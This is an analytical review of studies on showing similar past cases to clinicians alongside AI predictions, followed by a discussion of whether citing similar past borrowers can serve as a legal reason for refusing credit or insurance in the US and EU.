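Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested whether seeing similar past images helps clinicians more than seeing a model's prediction alone. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, 65 at each of three stages, with at least a day between stages. They worked alone at the first stage. At the second, they saw the estimate of an adapted ProtoPNet, given as a range of about two weeks. At the third, they also saw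 which patches of earlier images the network had matched with the new one.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates within the network's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |

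The error fell by 9.2 days in total, but 7.8 of those days came when participants saw only the prediction. Without that middle stage, the whole drop would have looked like a large benefit from explainable AI. The further 1.4-day drop with the prototypes could easily be chance, because the changes for the ten participants are compatible with anything from an average improvement of about four and a half days to a worsening of nearly two. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement and the small but significant rise in confidence. Neither trust nor agreement with the network changed significantly when the prototypes were added.

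Individual results differed widely from the averages. Six clinicians improved with the prototypes, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One of those who improved most went from agreeing with the network on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%. Another clinician lost interest in the network's opinion after seeing the prototypes, agreed with it on 69% of images instead of 97%, and did 4.4 days worse. On its own, the network had an average error of only 9.4 days, so anything that persuaded people to copy it was likely to help them. But a third clinician improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the network on little more than a third of the images, and wrote that it had predicted where to look. This clinician may have learned something from the prototypes rather than just copying the network.

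Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. Nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the fetal head and consult a growth chart, and they aren't trained to judge gestational age by eye. They may therefore have deferred to the network more than they would in their usual work.

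Nicolson and colleagues also measured over-reliance. They counted it whenever a clinician moved towards the network's estimate although the clinician's own first estimate had been closer to the truth. Under-reliance, ignoring the network when it was closer, was about twice as common at the third stage. The definition is a little harsh. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the clinician says 190 and the network says 215. If the clinician then moves to 200, the new estimate is perfect but still counts as over-reliance. (These numbers are invented.)

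### Strep throat and breast ultrasound

Two studies from 2024 reported better results, but with weaker comparisons. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, recruited 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard rule based on age and symptoms, and then four others using an AI prediction. The prediction came with one of three additions, chosen at random: figures on the system's accuracy, a chart of the features that mattered, or four photographs of other throats, two with the predicted diagnosis and two with the opposite one.

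| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with features | AI with example cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Strep cases recognised | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other cases recognised | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Stated understanding (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Much of the jump from 10% to 62% is due to the baseline. The Centor score gave even the patients who had strep a probability of only 11% to 17%, so a participant who followed it would have answered "no strep" every time. No group saw the prediction alone. The closest substitute is the group that saw accuracy figures, which recognised as many strep cases as the group with examples. The group with examples did better on patients without strep, but the difference was not significant.

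The AI was a mock-up that always gave the correct answer, so the example group's 76% agreement with it was also the group's accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish participants who compared the photographs carefully from those who simply followed the AI. Participants followed the AI far more often than the Centor score but did not report trusting it more, which shows that behaviour and stated trust can differ.

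In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used predictions from a real network, including its mistakes. Nine radiologists judged 120 breast lesions, half of them malignant, first alone and then with the network's probability of cancer, matching prototypes and a score for how much each prototype contributed. When classifying lesions as benign or malignant, the three junior radiologists gained an average of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy with the network's help, and the three senior radiologists gained 2.5. One junior radiologist recommended biopsies for 53% of the benign lesions, down from 70%, without missing any more cancers.

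The second reading added the probability and the prototypes together, so these gains don't show how much each contributed. Yan and colleagues also tested the probability alone and say that readers did better with the prototypes, but they give the figures only in a supplement. The readers were also revising their own earlier answers, and a second look can improve a diagnosis without any software.

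### Similar cases without a stated prediction

Another approach is to show clinicians past cases and let them draw the conclusion. In the purest version, clinicians also search for the cases themselves. Woeltjen, Niehoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an online reference system*, gave four radiologists CT scans of 101 patients with rare or atypical abdominal tumours and other lesions. After making a first diagnosis, the radiologists could consult STATdx, a commercial library with articles on more than 4,600 diagnoses and over 200,000 images.

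| Radiologist | Correct diagnosis alone | Correct diagnosis with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for 3 years | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Specialist for 1 year | 43.6% | 47.5% |
| Resident in 5th year | 46.5% | 58.4% |
| Resident in 2nd year | 25.7% | 27.7% |

Only the senior resident's accuracy improved significantly, but all four participants became significantly more confident. The most experienced radiologist diagnosed just one more of the 101 patients correctly. The least experienced participant also improved little, perhaps because people need a rough idea of the diagnosis to know which past cases to look up.

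A program that searches by image removes this obstacle. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, tested one with 36 radiologists, most of whom had little or no experience with scans of the eye socket. Each diagnosed eight patients, four with the program and four without it. They could use Google and the usual reference sites throughout, so the test fairly measured what the program adds to normal practice. Accuracy was 63% without the program and 74% with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

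Rumberger and colleagues also report a wider gap, 56% against 71%, between readings in which radiologists used only ordinary references and those in which they used only the program. This comparison overstates the program's benefit. Without the program, radiologists looked nothing up in 30% of readings because they recognised the diagnosis at once, so the 56% excludes these easy readings. When they had the program they nearly always used it, so the 71% includes easy readings.

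*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in dermatology. One dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 images of skin lesions, choosing among seven types. A day later they diagnosed the same images again, with each image shown beside the six most similar images from a library, labelled with their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 85%.

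The program stated no prediction, but readers could infer one by taking the most common label among the six neighbours. That label was right 89% of the time, which was better than the readers' average, and only two of the nine readers did better. The proper comparison would be with a message alone, such as "five of the six most similar lesions were melanomas", but no reader was shown one.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared three forms of support for the same kind of task. They found that a list of probabilities for each diagnosis helped people more than similar images did. This is direct evidence that a plain prediction can improve accuracy more than past cases do.

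Small studies can overstate how much similar past cases help clinicians. The abstract of *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) reports that diagnostic accuracy for lung disease rose from 35.7% to 53.6% with the system, but the two percentages come from different patients. On the same 14 patients, two residents' combined correct diagnoses rose from 10 to 13 out of 28, and one of the residents did not improve.

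In pathology, research has concentrated on the search itself. *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using artificial intelligence* describes a search of almost 30,000 slides from nearly 11,000 patients. On frozen sections, a majority vote among similar slides identified the cancer subtype with 93% accuracy for one bladder cancer and 99% for one ovarian cancer. These figures measure the accuracy of the vote, not of pathologists' decisions after seeing the slides. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, note that no such tool is widely used for diagnosis in pathology, and that adoption in radiology is also limited.

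### Persuasion and over-reliance

Accuracy can rise simply because seeing similar past cases makes people accept a program's answer more often. In an invented example, a clinician and a program disagree about whether each of 100 patients has cancer, so one of them must be right about each patient. The clinician switches to the program's answer 60% of the time without past cases and 90% of the time with them, whether or not the program is right.

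| Program is right in | Clinician gives in 60% of the time | Clinician gives in 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 disagreements | 36 more correct diagnoses | 54 more correct diagnoses |
| 40 of the 100 disagreements | 12 fewer correct diagnoses | 18 fewer correct diagnoses |

In the first row, a study would find that the cases improved accuracy, but clinicians would be no better at telling good advice from bad. The same habit of following the program's advice would do harm at a hospital where the program performs poorly. Researchers would detect this problem only by counting what happens when the program is wrong.

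Gassner and colleagues provide part of that count. With the similar images, readers corrected 224 of their earlier mistakes and changed 20 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20, the new diagnosis was the most common label among the neighbours. Corrections far outnumbered new mistakes, but it would be more informative to know how often readers who had been right switched to the neighbours' most common label when it was wrong. That label was wrong in more than 90 of the 900 readings, and Gassner and colleagues don't report how many of those readers had been right at first. Encouragingly, confidence rose much more for correct diagnoses (from 3.35 to 4.03 out of 5) than for wrong ones (from 2.72 to 2.90).

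In the eye-socket study, three radiologists diagnosed each patient with the program and three without it. Accuracy was higher with the program for 21 of the 48 patients and lower for nine. For three of those nine, two of the three radiologists were right without the program and none were right with it. With so few radiologists per patient, such reversals will sometimes happen by chance. But Rumberger and colleagues warn that radiologists may mistake a retrieved case for strong diagnostic evidence, and they did not test whether confusing or irrelevant cases caused the errors.

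Expertise may not protect against this. Tschandl and colleagues found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

### Outcomes that depend on treatment

A diagnosis describes a condition that existed before treatment, so an earlier patient's biopsy result does not depend on what the doctors did next. But survival and recovery depend partly on the treatment the patient received, which doctors did not choose at random.

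Spada and colleagues propose searching for earlier patients whose scans changed in a similar way over time, including in response to therapy, so that doctors have precedents for the whole course of a disease. Such a search could show a doctor what to look out for, but using it to guide treatment is much riskier. If an earlier patient's tumour shrank after a certain drug, the record doesn't show whether it would have shrunk without the drug.

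A group of similar patients has the same weakness. Suppose a program finds 200 earlier patients who match a new patient in age and diagnosis and have a similar scan. Half had surgery and half had drugs. Surgeons preferred to operate on robust patients, but the records don't mention frailty.

| | Surgery: survived two years | Drugs: survived two years |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
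| Frail patients | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All similar patients | 80 of 100 (80%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Robust and frail patients both did better with drugs, but the program has only the last row, in which surgery looks far better. Surgery looks better there because the surgeons operated mainly on people who were likely to live anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here frailty, affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If each treatment had gone to equal numbers of robust and frail patients, the survival rates in the two groups would give an overall rate of 65% for surgery and 72.5% for drugs.

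Showing only the most similar patient would make matters worse. A past surgical patient picked from this group has an 80% chance of having survived, and the doctor could not see from the screen that this person was unusually fit. A better similarity measure cannot help if frailty is missing from the records. If the records include it, the program should match patients on it and on anything else that influenced the choice of treatment. For a frail patient, the doctor would then see 8 survivors out of 20 and 40 out of 80. A randomised trial also deals with unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment, because chance assigns the treatment.

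Treatment can also hide a danger. If doctors sent every patient with a certain warning sign straight to intensive care and nearly all of them survived, the sign would look harmless in the records. A doctor who relied on those cases and kept the next patient on an ordinary ward would be withholding the care that had saved the others.

Care also changes over time. Suppose that a new drug has since raised two-year survival among frail patients from 50% to 70%. The table's records of frail patients would still be accurate, but they would describe a treatment that nobody would now choose, so the program would make the outlook seem too bleak. A past case should therefore come with its date and treatment as well as its outcome.

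### When a past case misleads

A single past patient is weaker evidence than the proportion of similar patients who survived, but is easier to picture and remember. In the invented example, eight of the 20 frail patients who had surgery survived and 12 died. A program could truthfully show a clinician any one of them, and the clinician's impression would depend on which one it showed.

With a rare disease, there may be too few comparable patients to give a useful proportion. If a library holds only two examples of a disease and the program shows the six nearest cases, at least four must be of other diseases, even if the search works perfectly. In the data used by Gassner and colleagues, ordinary moles made up about two-thirds of the images. When the new lesions were moles, 95% of the images shown (six per lesion) were also moles. The figure was 56% for a group of lesions that includes actinic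 keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage) and an early skin cancer. Rarity isn't the only factor, because the figure was 98% for dermatofibroma, a harmless growth that was even rarer than that group.

The choice of examples can also leave gaps. Yan and colleagues excluded lesions of intermediate suspicion from their prototypes so that each one would be a clear example of its kind. Radiologists need the most help with doubtful lesions, but they see only clear examples for comparison.

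A case base from another hospital can mislead clinicians because scanners, patients and labels differ between hospitals. These differences may also explain IAIA-BL's fall in accuracy at Emory. For example, most lumps of a certain appearance may be malignant at a cancer centre but few at a screening clinic. Rumberger and colleagues point out that centres and countries also classify lesions of the eye socket differently. Most of these reader studies provide little evidence about this problem. Gassner and colleagues took both the new lesions and the library from a single collection, and Yan and colleagues used one model of scanner.

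### When a poor match exposes an error

Like the radiologist using the mammogram network, a clinician who sees past cases, rather than only a probability, can compare them with the new case and overrule the program if the match is poor.

Clinicians can catch errors through the comparison only if matches look worse when the prediction is wrong. The breast ultrasound study casts some doubt on whether they do. When the network predicted the wrong diagnosis, most readers rejected its overall prediction and the weights it gave the prototypes, but they still agreed that the prototypes resembled the lesion. Yan and colleagues see this as evidence that prototypes offer a second check. But if the resemblance seemed good even when the prediction was wrong, it can't have revealed the error. The weights may have done so, or the readers may have trusted their own first diagnosis.

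Scans of different diseases can also look alike. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* reports that the lung scans its program retrieved scored 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity. In a separate test, when the new patient had an interstitial lung disease (inflammation or scarring of the tissue around the air sacs), 94% of the retrieved patients had one too. When the new patient had some other lung condition, only 64% of the retrieved patients were also outside the interstitial group.

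Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as a poor match. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, one radiologist judged 53% of the retrieved chest scans similar to the new one, and another judged 76% similar. Experience may affect these judgments. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, an expert found the retrieved lung scans relevant to 27 of 28 diagnoses, while the residents found them relevant about half the time.

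A poor match can also make clinicians distrust a good prediction. One clinician in the fetal ultrasound study could not understand why some prototypes came from completely different stages of pregnancy. Another found that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the new image. Both had spotted a real weakness in the explanation, but the network was much more accurate than they were, so ignoring it would usually have been a mistake.

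To test whether past cases help clinicians catch errors, researchers could show clinicians a set of predictions that includes a known number of wrong ones, with and without past cases, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. They would also need to count how many correct predictions clinicians reject, since clinicians who doubted every prediction would catch every error. Nicolson and colleagues came closest to running this test. They counted a response as appropriate if the clinician followed the network when it was closer to the truth than the clinician was, and ignored it when it was not. Clinicians responded appropriately 66% of the time with the prediction alone and 69% of the time with the prototypes, a difference that was not significant.

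## Past borrowers as reasons in credit and insurance

A clinician can disregard an unconvincing past case and make a different diagnosis, but a refused borrower who is unconvinced still doesn't get the loan. A reason in a refusal letter should at least let the applicant correct a mistake, argue back or do better next time, and "a customer like you defaulted" probably does none of these. Neither US nor European law requires a lender to cite another customer, but both provide considerable guidance on what counts as a reason.

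### What a US lender must say

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer, it must state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy.

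The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The lender must also name a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with repayment is unclear.

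By this standard, "a customer like you defaulted" is probably not a reason, because it names no factor in the applicant's own record. It may also misdescribe the decision, since most scoring systems add up points without searching for similar customers. A lender that used a nearest-neighbour classifier could defend the statement more easily, but it would presumably still have to name the features that made the two people alike.

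Under the commentary, a lender can identify the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 90.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Use of available credit | 10 | 28 | 25 |
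| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 93 | 110 |

The applicant's biggest gap is in use of available credit (18 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but in payment history (25 points) when compared with everyone. The commentary accepts both methods, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a refusal in which the main reason changed with the comparison group. When the applicant was compared with passing applicants whose histories of late payment were more similar, revolving credit (such as credit cards) became the largest contributor to the applicant's lower score. That group used 27% of its available credit on average. A lender that never shows anyone a past case may therefore still have to decide which past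 applicants are comparable.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) covered notices about decisions made by complex algorithms. The other (CFPB, 2023) covered whether lenders using AI could pick reasons from a sample form even if those reasons were inaccurate. Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate reasons. The regulation changed on 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the content of refusal notices.

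### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It applies beyond credit, unlike Regulation B, so it could also cover an insurance premium if the decision affects the customer significantly enough. A company that only supplies a credit score can be covered too. Mondaq reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that producing a score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

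The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

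The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, and the company has this duty however complicated the calculation is. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

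The case of a similar customer who defaulted doesn't give the applicant that kind of information. The case of a similar customer who got the loan comes closer, but the lender would still have to check with its model which differences between that customer and the applicant mattered. The judgment also mentions official guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples", but these are meant to illustrate the significance and consequences of the processing. A past customer's case might show what a low score leads to without explaining how the applicant got one.

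A newer law, Directive 2023/2225, deals specifically with consumer credit, and EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The text published by the Council of the EU requires lenders to assess consumers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear explanation, give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. Lenders can still use models trained on other borrowers' data, but a letter that mentions only another borrower's default gives no sign that the lender looked at the applicant's own circumstances.

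The GDPR's protections could still change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, included a proposal to weaken the article on automated decisions. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped that proposal.

### What a similar customer adds

The table shows how the two sets of rules might apply to four invented sentences from a refusal letter. The assessments are only interpretations of the rules, and no court has ruled on these sentences.

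| Sentence in the letter | US rules on credit | EU right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below our minimum." | Not enough | Not enough, since it doesn't explain the score |
| "A similar customer defaulted." | Probably not enough, since it names no factor | Probably not enough, since it doesn't identify the data used |
| "Recent missed payments and heavy use of available credit." | Enough if these were the principal reasons | Perhaps too little about how the lender used the data |
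| "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have passed." | Names a factor, but may omit other principal reasons | A court might accept it |

Describing a similar past customer can still be useful alongside proper reasons. If the lender describes a "similar" customer who missed three payments, and the applicant has never missed one, the applicant will suspect an error in the file. A list of factors such as "payment history" might not reveal the error as quickly. The applicant can also point out a difference the lender overlooked, such as having a permanent job.

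If ten of a lender's 100 comparable customers defaulted, the lender can truthfully cite one of those ten to each person it refuses without mentioning the 90 who did not default.

The comparison may also rest on features that a lender shouldn't use. US law prohibits credit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and marital status, and restricts the use of age. A program that matches customers on everything in their files could easily use these traits. Postcodes and other stand-ins for race are harder to police, especially since July 2026, when Regulation B dropped its "effects test". Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its effects.

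The EU's Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using social networks as a source for credit assessments. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring to argue for "justifiable" AI, distinguishes scoring based on financial flows from the social scoring that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Social scoring draws on personal or behavioural data from many contexts with no obvious bearing on the decision. A similarity measure that counts an applicant's friends or browsing habits would move a lender towards prohibited social scoring.

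### Case-based systems for lending and fraud

Examples of lenders giving customers case-based explanations are hard to find. Binns and colleagues tested different explanation styles and wrote in 2018 that companies had hardly begun to use them alongside real machine-learning systems. Later research has produced demonstrations, such as IBM's tutorial on showing loan officers similar past borrowers, and experiments on invented data.

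The experimental credit card system by Fungwacharakorn and colleagues combines a language model with opposing arguments drawn from past cases. A language model wrote short descriptions of applicants to match combinations of ten factors, such as insufficient income or significant assets. The researchers kept a description only if a model could recover exactly the right factors from it, so the text was much tidier than a real application. Each test set had just ten past cases and five new ones.

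In their worked example of such a system, a bank rejected one past applicant who had a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited history and insufficient income but a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The system rejects the application whether its default is approval or rejection. The second case is irrelevant because the new applicant lacks that employment record, and the good relationship has no effect because no past case includes it.

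This explanation is easy to follow, but both past cases are the bank's decisions, so they are not evidence that people with limited credit histories fail to repay. The list of negative factors also includes "young age", which a US lender could not freely use.

Groups of past borrowers can support a more informative reason than either case. An ordinary scorecard gives the same value to using 85% of available credit whether the person has a spotless 15-year file or a two-year file with recent late payments. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* instead estimates how much a feature matters given the rest of the file, and one of its methods counts outcomes among similar records. Suppose, with invented figures, that among people with long, clean files, 4% of heavy credit users default, compared with 3% of the others. Among people with short files and late payments,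 the rates are 30% and 15%. These past outcomes make "heavy use of credit" a much better reason for refusing someone in the second group.

In fraud and money-laundering review, the recorded outcome is often only a suspicion. If a bank freezes an account and the customer goes elsewhere, the bank may never learn whether the money was criminal. Showing an analyst a similar account that was frozen therefore gives a precedent for freezing the new one, but hardly any evidence of laundering. Past cases would be more useful if each record stated whether an investigation had confirmed the suspicion. Accounts that nobody investigated will look innocent in the records, even if they were used for laundering.

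### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender can see whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so when it searches for past borrowers similar to a new applicant, it searches only people it chose to lend to.

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for loans (the numbers here are invented). A loan officer interviews them and approves the 200 who seem to have secure jobs, but records nothing about their jobs. The lender could not know the figures for the refused applicants.

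| | Applicants | Defaulted, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Refused | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

The lender then replaces the officer with a program that looks up similar past customers. For a new applicant with a short history, the program finds that 95% of similar customers repaid. But if the lender approves every applicant like this one, a quarter of them will default. Adding more past customers won't correct the estimate if the same officer selected them all.

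The records alone can't show even roughly how large the error is. The default rate among all 1,000 applicants would be 1% if all 800 refused applicants would have repaid and 81% if none of them would have, and the records are consistent with either.

Selection can also hide good borrowers. If a lender has always refused people who recently became self-employed, its case base contains none of them. A search for a similar customer will return an employee, whose default is weak evidence about the self-employed. The lender could keep a mistaken policy for decades because it has no past cases that would reveal the mistake.

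The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. If it approved 80 of the 800, about 24 would default, which would reveal the 30% rate. If a default costs £2,000 and a repaid loan earns £200, the experiment would cost about £37,000. Some borrowers may also be harmed by debts they can't repay. European lenders may lend only if their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

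A cheaper option is to find out how refused applicants fared with other lenders. But another lender chose to approve the ones who got loans, so they are probably safer than those who did not. A third option is to estimate the missing outcomes with a model. This may improve a scorecard, but the lender must not then tell an applicant that one of these people was a customer who defaulted, because that person never had a loan.

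The US method of comparing an applicant's points with those of people who just passed doesn't require anyone's repayment record, so it can identify why the applicant failed the lender's test even when outcomes are missing. The test itself may still be poor, because the lender normally derives the points from the same selected borrowers.

This problem is smaller in insurance when the insurer charges more instead of refusing. Sarah, the driver who did not qualify for the cheapest tier, can still buy a policy, and the insurer will then see whether she makes a claim. But if the higher price drives her to a competitor, the insurer will have no record of her outcome either.

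### Showing one customer's record to another

A real past case is also a real person's financial history. Removing the name may not be enough. Suppose an insurer has 20,000 customers in a town and tells Sarah about Claire, who is 38, has driven for 18 years and drives 850 miles a month. If one customer in 50 is 38, one in ten of those has driven for 18 years, and one in 20 of those drives about that far, only two people fit. Anyone who knows Claire could then work out that she had an accident. (These proportions are invented.)

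The conflict arose in the Austrian case because a court-appointed expert thought that the woman could check Dun & Bradstreet's information only if she received a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Austrian court asked what to do when such a check requires other people's data. The CJEU answered that the company must give the supervisory authority or a court any data it considers protected. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't make a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

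That procedure could let a lender keep a real case available as evidence without sending it to every applicant. A regulator could check that the similar customer exists and that the lender didn't pick an unusual one. But the applicant would have to rely on the regulator's judgement, and a full review of each refusal would be too slow for routine lending.

Lenders could instead show aggregates, such as "12 of 40 customers with similar records defaulted". This is better evidence for predicting default than one person's history, although it hides differences within the group. For example, an applicant with a new job can't tell whether the 12 who defaulted had lost theirs. Aggregates can still expose people when groups are small. If all six customers in a group defaulted, anyone who knows that Claire belongs to it can infer that she defaulted.

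A synthetic customer is an invented person with realistic details. It can show how the lender's model behaves, but it isn't evidence of how anyone repaid. The same is true of the contrasts that Keane and Smyth assemble from several real people. Synthetic customers can also compromise privacy, because the program that generates them may reproduce a real person's record almost exactly.

The lender could also alter a real record. Replacing "38" with "35 to 40" keeps the record true and only makes the comparison less precise. Changing the facts is riskier. If the real customer missed three payments and the letter says two, an applicant who missed two will think that someone with the same record defaulted, when the real customer's record was worse.

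The design by Fungwacharakorn and colleagues reveals less than a full record would. It shows applicants which factors they share with a relevant earlier customer but never shows the text of the past case, so they can't check whether the model read it correctly.

These restrictions matter less inside the bank, where a loan officer may already have access to past files. The bank might sensibly show the officer real cases, and give the applicant specific reasons along with a figure for a group of past borrowers.

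### How people judge the explanation

Binns and colleagues ran an early study of how fair such explanations seem to the public. They first interviewed 19 people in a British city while each worked through 15 invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and bank accounts frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Every decision went against the person it affected. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

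Several participants objected to judging one person by another. One said the system should look at ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Another pointed out that nobody knew why a past borrower had failed to repay, and that he might have become terminally ill. One participant also complained that group statistics reduced a human being to a percentage. People were more accepting when an explanation identified something the applicant could realistically change.

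The complaint about being judged by other borrowers is right if the lender offers a single default as proof. Taken literally, though, it would rule out all statistical lending, including scorecards that never mention another customer. A letter that cites similar cases shows openly that the lender is predicting from other borrowers' records, which other explanations leave implicit. Some of the dislike may therefore be a reaction to prediction itself, and a lender shouldn't choose another style of explanation merely to hide how it predicts.

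Two online experiments then measured the effect of explanation style. In the first, 325 people judged 12 decisions each, in five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style throughout: a similar case, the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the result, or statistics for people in the same demographic groups. The fifth group saw no explanation. Style made little difference except to the perceived fairness of the process in loan decisions (p = 0.046) and the appropriateness of the factors (p = 0.001). The first result is weak evidence, because testing many combinations of decisions and questions will produce a few results like it by chance.

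In the second experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each explaining the decision in a different style. This time, the style affected people's ratings. They rated the similar case lower than the statement of what would have changed the result, both on the fairness of the process and on the appropriateness of the factors. In the loan decisions, they also thought the outcome was less deserved when it was explained with a similar case. The similar case sometimes scored lower than the other styles too, and had the most consistently negative effect of the four.

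Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one style of explanation get used to it and concentrate on the facts of each decision. A loan applicant who receives a single letter may not notice what it lacks, though someone who applies to several lenders is more likely to. A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that customers find a similar case adequate as an explanation.

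The experiments measured people's impressions of invented decisions. They did not test whether people could spot a wrong refusal or improve their next application. The participants had nothing at stake, and the explanations differed in length and content as well as style. Dodge and colleagues later compared four explanation styles using predictions of reoffending, but this is at most a partial replication, because fearing detention is very different from wanting a loan.

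## Past cases in criminal justice

Suppose a judge is about to sentence a man convicted of burglary. A program forecasts whether he will reoffend, based on whether similar defendants did. A database shows the judge what sentences other burglars received. The man's lawyer cites an appeal court's ruling that burgling an empty building is less serious. All three use past cases, but only the ruling the lawyer cites can have the full authority of precedent.

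In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) explain that common-law courts must follow earlier decisions "of the appropriate status", such as those of higher courts. Civil-law systems, which most of continental Europe uses, also treat high court rulings as binding, but lawyers there argue mainly from written codes and from commentaries that condense important decisions into general rules. If a court found for a defendant only because evidence was missing, its decision, even if binding, may not help a later defendant whose case has the same facts and better evidence. A strong precedent can also weaken as legal doctrine changes.

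Because a past sentence is a decision, a judge who departs from it may owe the offender a reason, but most past sentences don't bind later judges. Scotland has a few that carry more weight. According to Scottish Legal News' *Scottish Sentencing Council launches guideline judgment resource*, a 1995 Act lets appeal judges issue "guideline judgments", which advise other judges on the right sentence in similar cases.

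The behavior of other burglars after their release is not binding on anyone. It is also often poor evidence, since only 8% of the COMPAS records were consistent.

### An early experiment on fairness

Dodge and colleagues studied which explanations of a reoffending forecast people consider fair and which expose unfairness. In September 2018 they recruited 160 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about six defendants from the COMPAS data. For each defendant, the participant made a prediction, saw the program's forecast with an explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the program had made the forecast.

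Each participant saw only one of the four explanation styles that Binns and colleagues had used: matching defendants, the weight of each factor, the reoffending rate for each factor separately, or the changes that would have reversed the forecast.

The program used race as a factor, and changing only race reversed the forecast for 23 of the 1,056 defendants in the test data. The program's average confidence in these 23 forecasts was 52%, barely above chance. Half of the participants saw forecasts from a second version, trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment nearly eliminated the weight on race and left accuracy at about 67%.

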